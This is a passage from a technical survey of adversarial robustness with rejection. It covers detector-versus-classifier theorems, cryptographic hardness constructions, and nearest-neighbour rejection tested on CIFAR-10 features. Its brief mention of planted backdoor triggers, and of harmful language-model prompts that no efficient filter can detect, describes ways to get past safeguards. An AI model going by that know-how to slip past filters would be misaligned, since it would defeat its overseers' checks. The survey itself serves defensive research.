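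All of these results come from CPR's own designers, and a better attack could lower them. The 57.1% at 8/255 implies only that a plain classifier could reach 57.1% at 4/255, which is plausible. Better training has since achieved more than CPR did, with the leading plain model reaching 73.71% at 8/255. CPR could be added to such a model, but the gain would depend on how many images lie just inside the radius at which the model fails.

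### Do more robust networks reject better?

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested whether networks that resist attacks better also make better rejection decisions. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with seven methods under identical conditions and attacked them with a perturbation size of 8/255. They found only a weak connection.

For their main measure, AUGRC, the network accepts the images one by one, from most to least certain. AUGRC is the average, over these steps, of the share of all images that the network has accepted and mislabelled. If the network mislabels a share e of the images, the best possible AUGRC is e²/2, which the network achieves by ranking all its errors last.

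Standard adversarial training mislabelled 48.4% of attacked images. It scored 12.3%, where lower is better and the best possible score at that error rate was 11.7%. IKL-AT, a 2024 method, mislabelled only 43.8% and scored 11.3%, but its best possible score was 9.6%. IKL-AT scored better overall because it made fewer errors, though its gap from the best possible score was almost three times as large. In another test, three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping errors to at most 5% of accepted labels.

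Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT, in which the network gives an amount of evidence for each label instead of a probability. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With ten labels, each label gets 10% if there is no evidence, while 90 units for "cat" and none for the rest give "cat" 91%. The network rejects an input if the probabilities are too evenly spread. Training keeps the evidence the network gives for each label on a clean image close to what it gives on the attacked version.

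Averaged over clean and attacked images, EV-AT labelled 71.84% correctly and had an AUGRC of 6.52%, compared with 70.29% and 7.68% for the strongest earlier method. But the benchmark uses standard attacks that ignore the rejection rule. An attack that also maximised the evidence for a wrong label would test EV-AT's rejections harder, as similar attacks did for CCAT.

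## Can an efficient detector exist where no efficient robust classifier does?

An efficient detector can exist where no efficient robust classifier does on some artificial tasks, if certain problems from cryptography are as hard as they seem. In one of these tasks, a simple check prevents every error that an attacker could cause by changing up to a fifth of an input's bits. No efficient classifier without a reject option does better than guessing on this task when a tenth of the bits are changed at random. Nobody has proved anything similar for images.

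Tramèr's theorem allows for tasks that have an efficient robust detector but no efficient robust classifier. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The theorem guarantees that if a detector is robust at radius ε, a classifier with no reject option can be robust at ε/2, but it does not guarantee that this classifier is efficient, even if the detector is. The classifier has to search around each input the detector rejects, and nobody knows a fast way to do this when the detector is a neural network.

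A construction that turned every efficient detector into an efficient plain classifier would close this gap. Tramèr calls finding such a construction the main open problem but thinks it implausible that one exists, at least if it is based on such a search. Finding a task with an efficient detector at ε and provably no efficient plain classifier at ε/2 would instead show that no such construction exists.

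The theorem yields only a slow classifier without a reject option, so a proof that robust classifiers are hard to learn or run doesn't rule out an efficient detector. Whether one exists has to be determined separately for each task.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn or to run

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn gave an early example in 2018 (recounted in Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019, *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*). Few samples are enough to learn a robust classifier for their task, but any learner that can only query statistical averages of the data needs exponentially many queries.

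A follow-up with Lee extended this to all efficient learners, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. Each input in one class is a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. Each input in the other class is a 1 followed by truly random bits. The first bit identifies the class unless an attacker changes it. A classifier then has to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which is feasible only with a secret that the examples don't reveal.

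A classifier with the secret is robust, but Degwekar and colleagues point out that it can efficiently correct only a fixed number of flipped bits, because it tries every possible set of flips. They removed this limit with an error-correcting code and a pseudorandom function F, which uses a secret key to turn any string x into a bit that nobody without the key can predict. The two classes are

$$(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,F(x)))\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,1-F(x)))$$

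A classifier with the key decodes the second part, computes F(x) and compares it with the stored bit. It still works when an attacker flips an eighth of the bits. If an attacker erases the first bit, a classifier trained by an efficient learner does no better than chance. Replacing F with a function that no efficient algorithm can predict, even with a key, gives a task that has a slow robust classifier but no efficient one.

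A reject option doesn't help on these tasks. Suppose an attacker changes the first bit of a class 0 input to 1. The result is a 1 followed by an encoding of x and F(x), while a clean class 1 input is a 1 followed by an encoding of x and 1 − F(x). A detector without the key can't tell them apart. If it labels a share p of clean class 1 inputs correctly, it also accepts about a share p of the altered class 0 inputs, with the wrong label. With equally common classes, its robust risk with detection at a radius of one bit is at least about

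$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\,p=\tfrac12$$

Degwekar and colleagues doubt that natural tasks behave this way. They proved that if an efficient robust classifier exists but no efficient learner can find one, the task yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Such functions are basic to cryptography, and it would be surprising if a task like sorting photographs yielded one. The proof assumes that a single attack defeats every efficient learner, so it doesn't cover attacks that must be tailored to each classifier.

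### Checking a codeword and decoding one

Degwekar and colleagues give another task, built from a random linear code, on which detection is easier than classification. A codeword of a linear code is a string of bits that passes a list of parity checks, each requiring a certain group of bits to contain an even number of ones. The code has 2ⁿ codewords of 8n bits each. A class 0 input is a random codeword, and a class 1 input is a random codeword with every bit flipped.

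A detector can handle an input as follows:

1. If the input passes all the parity checks, return 0.
2. If it passes them after every bit is flipped, return 1.
3. Otherwise, reject it.

The detector labels every clean input correctly. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker has to turn a codeword into a flipped codeword or the reverse. In a random code, every codeword almost certainly differs from every flipped codeword in more than a fifth of its bits. For n = 1,000, inputs have 8,000 bits, and the probability that some pair differs in 1,600 bits or fewer is below 2⁻¹²⁰⁰. The detector therefore withstands any change to up to a fifth of the bits, even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

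Tramèr's theorem implies that a slow plain classifier can withstand changes to a tenth of the bits by finding the nearest clean input, which is always in the right class. An efficient plain classifier would have to tell noisy codewords from noisy flipped ones, and the obstacle is the problem of learning parity with noise. If an attacker flips a random tenth of a codeword's bits, no known efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a random string. The best known algorithms take time nearly exponential in n.

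Degwekar and colleagues assume that the problem stays hard even for someone who could study the code beforehand for unlimited time and keep a short set of notes. Under this assumption, noisy words from both classes look random, so every efficient plain classifier is right only about half the time.

Degwekar and colleagues don't discuss detectors, but their result implies that the task has an efficient detector when a fifth of the bits can be flipped and no efficient plain classifier when a tenth can. If their assumption is true, Tramèr's detector-to-classifier theorem therefore can't be made efficient. The assumption covers every constant share of flipped bits, so even a construction that kept only a hundredth of the detector's radius would be inefficient.

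A variant shows a gap in difficulty between learning a detector and learning a plain classifier, under only the standard assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. The code now has a secret set of parity checks that each involve only about √n/3 bits. After up to √n flips, at most a third of these checks fail for a class 0 input, and at least two thirds fail for a class 1 input. A classifier that uses these checks is therefore efficient and robust. An efficient learner that isn't given the checks does no better than chance once an attacker flips about √n/3 random bits.

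Basic linear algebra on the training examples recovers the code, which is enough for the detector to recognise clean inputs without the secret checks. Since a classifier that withstands √n flips exists, inputs from the two classes must differ in more than 2√n bits, so the detector withstands 2√n flips. For n = 3,600, that is 120 flips in an input of 28,800 bits, while the attack on learned plain classifiers makes only 19.

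### Signing the clean inputs

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) makes tampering detectable by attaching a digital signature to each clean input. A signer uses a secret key to compute a short signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message.

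Garg and colleagues start with any task and any ordinary classifier for it. Each clean input in their modified task consists of the original input x, a signature of x, and the public key needed to check the signature. Their detector returns the ordinary classifier's label for x if the signature is valid and rejects the input if it isn't.

Every input gets a new pair of keys and includes the public one. With one pair for the whole task, the classifier would have to receive the public key separately from the training examples, and only the holder of the secret key could generate examples. An attacker could otherwise replace the public key in an input with their own and sign whatever they like, so the key is stored in an error-correcting code, which prevents a limited number of flips from turning it into a different key.

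Suppose x is an image of 10,000 bits, the signature takes 500 bits, and the encoded key takes 40,000 bits and survives any 4,000 flips. The ordinary classifier mislabels 5% of clean images, and an attacker who flips 20 bits of the image can fool it on 90%. An efficient attacker who can flip up to 4,000 bits of the whole input has these options:

- **Change the signature.** The image stays the same, so the detector either rejects the input or returns the label it would have given anyway.
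- **Change the image.** The old signature is no longer valid, and the attacker can't compute a new one.
- **Change the key.** The detector corrects the flipped bits and recovers the original key.

The attacker therefore succeeds on at most about 5% of images, the ones the classifier gets wrong without an attack. An attacker with unlimited time can change the 20 bits and then try the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible signatures until one is valid. This attack flips at most 520 bits and succeeds on 90% of images.

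Robust risk with detection includes such forgeries, so the signed detector has a risk of at least 90% at 520 flips. Tramèr's construction would also fail on this detector, because the construction's unlimited search for an accepted input could return one with a forged signature.

### When the label is hard to recover

An invalid signature shows that something has changed, but not what the original label was. A plain classifier could try to undo the attack by searching for a nearby image that matches the signature, but there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to flip 20 of 10,000 bits, which is too many to check. A better method might still label the altered image correctly, so the signature alone doesn't prove that the label is hard to recover.

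Signing the inputs of Degwekar and colleagues' task with a hard function does prove it. Let g be a function with one-bit outputs that no efficient algorithm can predict better than chance. An input of class b, where b is 0 or 1, consists of

$$\big(b,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,g(x)\oplus b),\ \text{signature},\ \text{encoded key}\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the stored bit is g(x) if b = 0 and the opposite of g(x) if b = 1. The signature covers the first two parts.

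An attacker sets the first bit, b, to 0 and overwrites the signature with zeros, which takes at most 501 flips if the signature has 500 bits. The attacker has to destroy the signature because a classifier could otherwise try both values of b and see which one makes it valid. The detector finds an invalid signature and rejects the input. A classifier without a reject option has to return a label, which the encoded part still determines. A slow classifier can recover the label by computing g(x) and comparing it with the stored bit, but an efficient one can only guess.

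Although neither paper states it, their results together imply that an efficient detector withstands thousands of flips by efficient attackers, while no efficient plain classifier withstands 501. This guarantee is weaker than the one for linear codes, where the detector also withstands attackers with unlimited time.

### What the signature results prove about rejection

Garg and colleagues write that their construction shows that tamper detection is useful for robustness. But their theorem compares how efficient and unlimited attackers do against the same detector. It doesn't show that a plain classifier would do worse against an efficient attacker.

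They also describe a classifier with no reject option that computational hardness protects in the same way. In its task, a class 1 input contains many copies of a valid signature, and a class 0 input contains many copies of an invalid one. The classifier returns 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to damage every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes too many flips, or forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, but an attacker with unlimited time can forge one copy and make the classifier wrong on every class 0 input, which is half of all inputs.

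Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, and examples are easy to generate, then some problems whose solutions are easy to check must be hard to solve even on average. Nobody has proved that such problems exist, so results of this kind must rely on unproven assumptions. It is still unknown whether computational limits could protect natural tasks such as image classification.

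### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies defences in which every party has to be efficient. The defender trains a model f and shows it to an attacker, who replies with a batch of inputs. In a defence by detection, the defender has to flag the batch unless f answers nearly all of it correctly. In a defence by mitigation, the defender can compute new answers after seeing the batch, and has to flag it unless nearly all of those answers are correct. Both kinds of defence are allowed to flag clean batches only rarely.

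For classification, a task provably has a defence by detection exactly when it has a defence by mitigation. To turn a detector into a defence by mitigation, the defender returns the classifier f's answers along with the detector's flag. To turn a mitigation into a detector, the defender runs the mitigation, compares its answers with f's, and flags the batch if too many differ.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 inputs and the target error rate is 1%. The proof works with these limits, which hold with high probability:

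- **Clean batches.** The model and the mitigation each get at most 20 answers wrong. They therefore differ on at most 40 inputs, and the defender doesn't flag the batch.
- **Attacked batches.** Suppose f gets more than 70 answers wrong but differs from the mitigation on at most 40. Then the mitigation gets more than 30 wrong, so it must have flagged the batch itself.

This conversion is efficient, unlike Tramèr's. But a defence by mitigation is still allowed to flag inputs, so the conversion doesn't turn a detector into a plain classifier. On the task with linear codes, for example, the parity-check detector already counts as a defence by mitigation, because it can flag altered words without recovering their labels.

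The proof works only if each input has one correct label. In generative tasks, a prompt may have many correct answers, and Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task on which mitigation works but detection doesn't.

Each input in this task has a level k and includes a short proof that whoever made it knew k different signatures. A correct answer is another such item, with a level of at least k + √k, rounded down. Signatures come only from training examples, so a model trained on K examples can answer inputs only up to a level of roughly K. An attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model's answer back as the next input. Starting from level 100, for instance, the level rises to 110, 120 and 130. About 2√K steps are enough to reach inputs the model can't answer.

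Half of all natural inputs are encrypted in a way that still allows computation on them. The attacker encrypts the hard input too, so no efficient detector can tell that its level is unusual. A mitigation defence draws about √K new examples that the attacker hasn't seen and uses the extra signatures to answer. Detection fails even if the detector can draw far more examples, because f is already fixed and the detector can only flag f's mistakes. The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows arbitrary computation on encrypted data.

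### An attack or a defence for every classification task

In October 2026, Gluch and Goldwasser released a revised version of the paper with Struss, under a new title. It proves that every learnable classification task has either an attack that transfers to all smaller defenders or a defence against all smaller attackers. Size means the number of gates in a circuit, which roughly corresponds to running time. If the losing side has size √S, the winning side needs size of about S, ignoring logarithmic factors and the computation needed to run the model. For example, it needs about a trillion gates against opponents with a million.

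The proof treats the choice of attacker and defender as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker picks a small circuit that produces an input. The defender picks a small circuit that labels the input and decides whether to flag it. Apart from a factor close to 1, the defender's score is

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct label}]}{1-c}+\frac{\text{difference in flag rate between attacked and natural inputs}}{s}$$

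where c and s are constants that set how strong the attack has to be. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value v. The attacker can choose circuits at random in a way that keeps every defender's expected score to at most v, and the defender can choose them in a way that guarantees at least v against every attacker.

If v is below 1, the attacker's randomized strategy is a transferable attack. Neither term can reach 1, so every small defender is wrong more than a fraction c of the time and flags attacked inputs at nearly the same rate as natural ones. If v is at least 1, the defender's randomized strategy either labels an attacker's inputs well or flags them at a different rate from natural ones. A mixture of roughly √S circuits of size √S is enough for a nearly optimal strategy, and a single circuit containing all of them has size about S, which accounts for the quadratic gap.

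The defender still has to publish one fixed model f before the attacker moves, and f may be wrong where the mixture is right. The defender therefore tosses a secret coin to decide whether to use the mixture's flags or to flag every input on which f and the mixture disagree. The two seldom disagree on natural inputs, so an attack that fools only f changes the flag rate.

This step also requires each input to have a unique correct label. If an input had many correct answers, a disagreement wouldn't show that f had made a mistake. The revision describes a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence with a model fixed in advance. Answering an input in this task means continuing a long step-by-step computation, so a defender who can compute after seeing the attacker's input only has to continue from where that input stops.

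The guarantee for classification is weaker than the word "defence" may suggest. With an error parameter of 1%, the proof's constants give either an attack that makes every smaller defender wrong at least 10% of the time, or a defence. Against each attacker, the defence's model must be wrong on less than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or the defence must flag those inputs at a rate that differs from its rate on natural inputs by at least 0.005 percentage points. The definition sets no limit on how many natural inputs the defence may flag.

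### Arbitrary inputs and small perturbations

Neither result by Gluch and Goldwasser settles whether an efficient detector at radius ε yields an efficient plain classifier at ε/2. Their attackers can submit any input, not just one within a fixed distance of a clean input. Their definitions measure the share of errors in a batch and the rate of flags, rather than the worst case around each clean input. Their defenders can also always flag inputs, so none of them has to label every input.

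The task with linear codes addresses that question, but its clean inputs obey exact rules that almost every change breaks. Photographs follow no known rules of this kind, and the density estimates that detectors use instead have proved easy to fool. Tramèr also argues that human vision, which seems robust, must rely on some efficient process. If so, hardness results like these don't apply to natural images, although finding that process may still be difficult.

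Computational limits affect the detection of other attacks too. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for decision trees, detecting a planted trigger (an input on which an attacker has secretly changed the model's behaviour) can be faster than learning. Ball and colleagues proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

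## When does rejection defeat an attacker that no plain classifier can withstand?

Rejection can defeat an attacker who can move an input's features any distance but can't choose the direction. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proved this for attacks in feature space. Every plain classifier that works from the features fails against this attacker, but a simple rule that rejects unfamiliar feature vectors almost never fails if the classes are well separated.

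### How a small change to an input moves its features far

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that moving the input a distance t never moves the output more than Lt. Typical neural networks don't satisfy this for any small L, so a change too small to see in an image can move its feature vector a long way.

Balcan and colleagues give an artificial example. Clean inputs have whole-number coordinates, and the attacker can move each one by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1/4. The network computes

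$$F(x)=x+\langle w,\;x-[x]\rangle\,w$$

where [x] is the whole-number point nearest to x, the angle brackets denote the dot product, and w is a long random vector, different for each whole-number point. A clean input stays where it is, because x − [x] is zero. But if w has length 100, moving an input by 0.1 along w moves its features by about 1,000. Moving it by 0.1 at right angles to w moves them by only 0.1. The network therefore stretches the small ball around each clean input into a long needle, and the attacker can't choose which way the needle points.

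The model generalises this example. Each input x has a feature vector F(x) with n₂ dimensions. A subspace S with n₃ dimensions is drawn at random for each input, and the attacker may move F(x) to any point of F(x) + S. This set is a random line through F(x) if n₃ = 1 and a random plane if n₃ = 2. The attacker knows the network, the classifier, the input, its true label and S. The true label never changes, because the change to the input itself is assumed to be small.

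Image data doesn't seem to force networks to behave like this. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the classes in real image datasets are well separated, and proved that functions that change slowly near the data can be both accurate and robust on these datasets. Balcan and colleagues consider a network that has already been trained, perhaps adversarially, and whose features an attacker can still move too far, and they propose changing only its final step.

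### Why every plain classifier fails

A plain classifier assigns every point of feature space to one of two or more classes. Balcan and colleagues proved that, for any such classifier and any small δ, at least one class is vulnerable to attack. For at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs in that class, at least a share 1/2 − δ of all directions lead to a point with a wrong label. This holds even if the network gathers each class into a tight cluster far from the others.

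The proof compares volumes inside a very large ball:

1. Choose a distance s such that at least a share 1 − δ of each class has features within s of the origin.
2. Take a ball around the origin that is so large that shifting it by s leaves at least a share 1 − δ of its volume inside the original ball.
3. At least one class fills no more than half of this ball. Call it y. A random point in the ball has a label other than y with probability at least 1/2.
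4. Take an input of class y whose features lie within s of the origin, and centre a ball of the same size on them. The two balls almost coincide, so a random point in the new one has a wrong label with probability at least 1/2 − δ.
5. Picking a random point in the new ball amounts to picking a random direction from its centre and then a distance. At least a share 1/2 − δ of the directions must therefore contain a point with a wrong label.

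The same argument implies a stronger limit when there are many classes. If a class fills a share p of the ball, an attacker can defeat most of that class's inputs in at least a share 1 − p − δ of directions. The classes' shares add up to 1, so with ten equally common classes the attacker succeeds at least about 90% of the time on average.

Redrawing the boundary can protect one class only by exposing others. Suppose a classifier labels a small ball around the A inputs "A" and everything else "B". Few lines through a B input pass through the ball, so B is nearly safe, but every line through an A input leaves the ball, so A has no protection. If the boundary is flat instead, almost every line through an input of either class crosses it. The attacker can move both ways along a line, so the attacker nearly always wins.

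The proof assumes that the attacker can move features any distance. In 512 dimensions with δ = 1%, the large ball needs a radius of about 900 times s. Real networks limit how far features can move, as Balcan and colleagues acknowledge, so a plain classifier might do better against a real attacker than the theorem suggests.

The random direction matters too. Suppose class A is at (1, 1, 1) in feature space and class B is at (−1, −1, −1), and the attacker may change any one coordinate by any amount. A plain classifier that uses the majority sign of the coordinates is never wrong, because two coordinates always keep their original sign. A random direction changes all three coordinates, which defeats the majority vote.

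### Rejecting whatever is far from the training data

The detector uses the training examples' feature vectors, a threshold τ and a separation distance σ:

1. Before any inputs arrive, it deletes every training example that lies within σ of a training example from another class.
2. Given an input, it finds the nearest remaining training example in feature space.
3. If that example is closer than τ, the detector returns its label. Otherwise it rejects the input.

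With an infinite τ, this is the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which has to label everything and so fails like any other plain classifier.

To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker must bring the features within τ of a training example from another class. Being able to move the features any distance doesn't help much, because in 512 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of any particular training example. A random line through F(x) therefore hardly ever comes much closer to that example than F(x) already is.

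Let r be the distance from F(x) to the nearest training example of another class, and m the number of training examples. For an attacker confined to a line, the chance of success is at most

$$m\left(\frac{\tau}{r}\right)^{n_2-1}$$

To see why, suppose one training example lies at distance D from F(x). The lines through F(x) that pass within τ of the example form a double cone, which cuts two caps from a sphere of radius D around F(x). Each cap has a rim of radius τ and less area than a hemisphere of radius τ. The two caps therefore cover at most a share (τ/D)^(n₂−1) of the large sphere, which is also the share of lines that pass within τ of the example. Summing these probabilities over all m examples gives the bound. Balcan and colleagues state it for τ much smaller than r, but the comparison of areas holds for every τ below r.

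Suppose τ/r = 0.9, with 512 feature dimensions and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The bound is then

$$50{,}000\times 0.9^{511}\approx 2\times10^{-19}$$

The bound changes quickly as τ approaches r. When τ/r is 0.97, the bound is about 0.9%, and at 0.98 it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. So the classes don't have to be many times farther apart than τ, but the guarantee doesn't cover any input within τ of another class.

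For subspaces of any dimension, the bound is

$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}}\right)^{n_2-n_3}+m\,c_0^{\,n_2-n_3}$$

where c and c₀ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify, with c₀ between 0 and 1. The proof builds the subspace one random direction at a time. Each new direction lets the attacker remove one more component of the gap to a training example, so only the part of the gap outside the subspace remains. That part usually has length close to

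$$D\sqrt{1-n_3/n_2}$$

The second term covers the small chance that it is much shorter. The argument for a single line applies at each step in the remaining dimensions.

With 512 feature dimensions, an attacker who controls 100 directions can typically reduce the distance to a training example by only about 10%, and one who controls 200 can reduce it by about 22%. When τ/r = 0.7 and m = 50,000, an attacker who controls 100 directions succeeds less than once in a million tries, based on calculating the probabilities directly, without the unspecified constants. The protection disappears if the attacker controls nearly all 512 directions.

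Too many training examples can also weaken the bound, because each gives the attacker another target. If their number grows exponentially with n₂ − n₃, balls of radius τ around them could surround F(x) so that every line through F(x) hits one. In that case, Balcan and colleagues suggest using only a random sample of the examples.

### Keeping false rejections low

A tiny τ would stop nearly every attack but also reject nearly every clean input. The detector accepts a clean input only if a training example lies within τ of it, so the training examples must cover the regions where clean inputs occur. Balcan and colleagues give two conditions under which the training examples cover these regions.

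In the first, N balls of radius τ/2 cover all but a share δ of clean inputs, and each ball contains at least a share β of them. Any two points in the same ball are within τ of each other, so the detector accepts every clean input whose ball contains a training example. With probability at least 1 − γ, every ball contains one if

$$m\ \ge\ \frac1\beta\ln\frac N\gamma$$

For example, suppose the clean features fill 512 small, equally likely balls, each centered on a different coordinate axis at distance 1 from the origin. About 5,550 training examples are enough for every ball to contain at least one with 99% probability. If τ is just below 1/3, points in different balls are more than 1.08 apart, so a line attacker has practically no chance either.

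The other condition concerns how fast the data spread out. Clean features have doubling dimension d if doubling the radius of a ball around any of them never increases the share of clean inputs inside it by more than a factor of 2ᵈ. If the features span a total width of W, then

$$m\ \ge\ \left(\frac{2W}{\tau}\right)^{d}\left(d\ln\frac{4W}{\tau}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

training examples are enough to put one within τ of every clean input, with probability at least 1 − δ. For W = 2τ and δ = 1%, this is about 140 examples if d = 2 but about 27 million if d = 10. The rule therefore needs a network whose features vary in few directions within each class, even though feature space itself has many dimensions.

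Deleting outliers helps when a few training examples lie among those of another class, because it increases the distance between the remaining examples of different classes. But clean inputs near a deleted example may lose their only close neighbour, and the detector then rejects them.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising τ never lowers the attacker's success rate and never increases the false-rejection rate. A designer should therefore pick the smallest τ that keeps the false-rejection rate on held-out clean inputs within a tolerable limit.

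A designer with no fixed limit can minimise a weighted sum instead:

$$\text{robust error}+c\times\text{false-rejection rate}$$

Here robust error is the share of inputs for which the attacker can get a wrong label accepted, and c (not the constant in the earlier bound) is the weight of a false rejection relative to a robust error. With c = 1/2, one more percentage point of robust error is as bad as two more points of false rejections.

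The best threshold τ depends on the data. Balcan and colleagues calculated it for two classes spread along two short line segments, far apart in a plane. There, the best τ is nearly inversely proportional to the number of training examples, because denser examples leave smaller gaps to cover. If examples are scarce and the penalty for rejecting is small enough, the best choice is to reject everything.

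They also consider a designer who faces a series of T batches of inputs from related tasks and must set τ before each one. Their algorithm picks a threshold at random, favouring those that would have done well on earlier batches. Its total loss exceeds that of the best single threshold by an amount that grows only slightly faster than √T, so the average excess per batch shrinks towards zero as T grows. This assumes that after each batch the designer learns how every threshold would have done, not just the chosen one.

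Another variant gives each training example its own threshold, equal to its distance from the nearest example of another class in a second training set. The guarantee for this version limits wrong labels only on clean inputs. With 1,000 examples in the first set, it requires 400,000 in the second to hold the rate of wrong labels to at most 5% with 95% probability.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 features

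Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on 512-dimensional features from networks trained by contrastive learning, which places related images close together in feature space and unrelated ones far apart. The supervised version treats images with the same label as related. The self-supervised version uses no labels and treats differently cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of one image as related.

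For each test image, a random line was drawn through its features, and it was computed exactly whether any point on the line would be accepted and given the wrong label. A linear classifier on the same features failed on every image, though without an attack it mislabelled only 5.6% of images with supervised features and 8.9% with self-supervised ones. The table gives the results for the nearest-neighbour rule.

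| Features | τ | σ | Wrong labels on clean images | Robust error | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3.0 | 0 | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | 3.0 | 2.7 | 6.2% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 0 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5.6% | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
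| Self-supervised | 3.0 | 0 | 15.4% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Self-supervised | 3.0 | 2.7 | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Self-supervised | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 33.4% |
| Self-supervised | 2.0 | 0 | 14.3% | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| Self-supervised | 2.0 | 1.8 | 10.0% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Self-supervised | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 49.9% |

The best setting, with supervised features and both distances at 2.0, has a robust error of 4.8% and rejects 3.3% of clean images. Robust risk with detection counts both errors, so it is at most their sum, 8.1%. The detector labels 92.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.4% for the linear classifier. With both distances at 3.0, robust error falls to 2.8%, but 10.6% of clean images are rejected, so the upper bound on the risk rises to 13.4%.

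Deleting outliers accounts for much of this robustness. Without it, attacks on the supervised features succeed on 33.4% of images at τ = 2.0 and 60.5% at τ = 3.0. The theoretical bound for well-separated classes would be practically zero, so many images must lie too close to a training example of another class for it to apply. Balcan and colleagues also found that the nearest training example belonged to the same class for 94.3% of images with supervised features and 84.5% with self-supervised ones, but this doesn't guarantee a wide gap between the classes.

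The nearest-neighbour rule works because it rejects nearly all of feature space, including regions where a linear classifier would be extremely confident. Rejecting only inputs near the linear classifier's decision boundary would not have stopped the attacker, who can move the features past a rejection band of any width.

For subspaces with more dimensions, Balcan and colleagues used a faster attack that tries only the point in the subspace closest to each training example. With supervised features and τ = 1.0, the attack failed to get a wrong label accepted on 94.5% of images when the subspace was a line, 86.3% when it had 100 dimensions and 74.7% when it had 200. These figures are upper limits on robustness, because the attack can miss errors. Against the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier on a line, it failed on 93.5% of images, although the exact attack succeeds on nearly all of them.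 They consider the faster attack a good approximation only for small τ, and they don't report what share of all clean images the detector rejected at τ = 1.0.

### Why the factor of two still holds

The detector withstands unlimited movement along most lines, which no plain classifier does. This is compatible with Tramèr's detector-to-classifier theorem because the classifier in Tramèr's construction uses information about which changes the attacker could have made, while the plain classifiers here don't.

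Suppose feature space is a plane, with class A at (0, 0) and class B at (10, 0), and the attacker moves an A input straight up to (0, 1000). A plain classifier designed for an attacker who can only move inputs vertically can search the vertical line through that point, find the training example at (0, 0), and return A. A plain classifier designed without information about the direction can't do this, because a B input could have reached the same point along a slightly slanted line. The detector rejects the point in either case, so it doesn't need that information.

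The same argument works for any known subspace S. Adding two vectors in S gives another vector in S, so the classifier has to search exactly the points that the attacker could have reached. If the detector accepts F(x) with the right label and accepts no wrong label anywhere in F(x) + S, every accepted point that the search finds has the right label. The plain classifier then withstands the same attacker as the detector. Halving the radius makes no difference here because perturbations within S can be any size.

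If S is unknown, the classifier would have to search in every direction, and some lead to training examples of the wrong class. The detector isn't robust in every direction either. In the plane, with τ = 1, it fails on the roughly 6% of lines through the A input that pass within 1 of (10, 0). It still has an advantage because the attacker rarely gets one of those lines, and in 512 dimensions almost never does.

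A classifier that has access to the original input, not just the features, can recover the label another way. In the example with whole-number inputs, it can round every coordinate to the nearest whole number, which undoes any change of up to 1/4. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover such a classifier. Tramèr's construction also searches among inputs, where the attacker's changes are small, so it avoids the problem of unknown directions in feature space.

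### Attackers who can steer

Real attackers usually try to choose the direction. They know the network and can look for a small change to the image that moves its features towards a particular class. Balcan and colleagues agree that no defence works if the attacker can move features any distance in every direction, and they present their model as an abstraction. Their experiments move features along randomly chosen lines and never alter an image, so they don't test whether attacks on real images also move features along random lines.

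Balcan and colleagues also extend the guarantee to attackers whose subspaces aren't uniformly random. If no subspace is more than κ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, the attacker's chance of success is at most κ times what it would be under that distribution. In the earlier example, where the bound was 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, the chance is at most 0.2% even when κ = 10¹⁶.

That allows less steering than it seems to, because directions in high-dimensional space are spread out. In 512 dimensions, an attacker with κ = 10¹⁶ could pick random lines within about 69 degrees of a target, whereas a completely random line is almost always more than 82 degrees away. If the attacker can get within 50 degrees, κ is about 10⁶⁰ and the guarantee is useless. At that angle, the attack succeeds in the earlier example if the input's own class is tightly clustered around the input.

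Earlier attacks on detectors show that steering is possible on at least some networks. Carlini and Wagner evaded Feinman's density rule, which resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, and Tramèr and colleagues broke Roth's detector by matching an image's scores to those of a clean image from another class. A nearest-neighbour threshold would offer little protection if an attacker could match features that closely.

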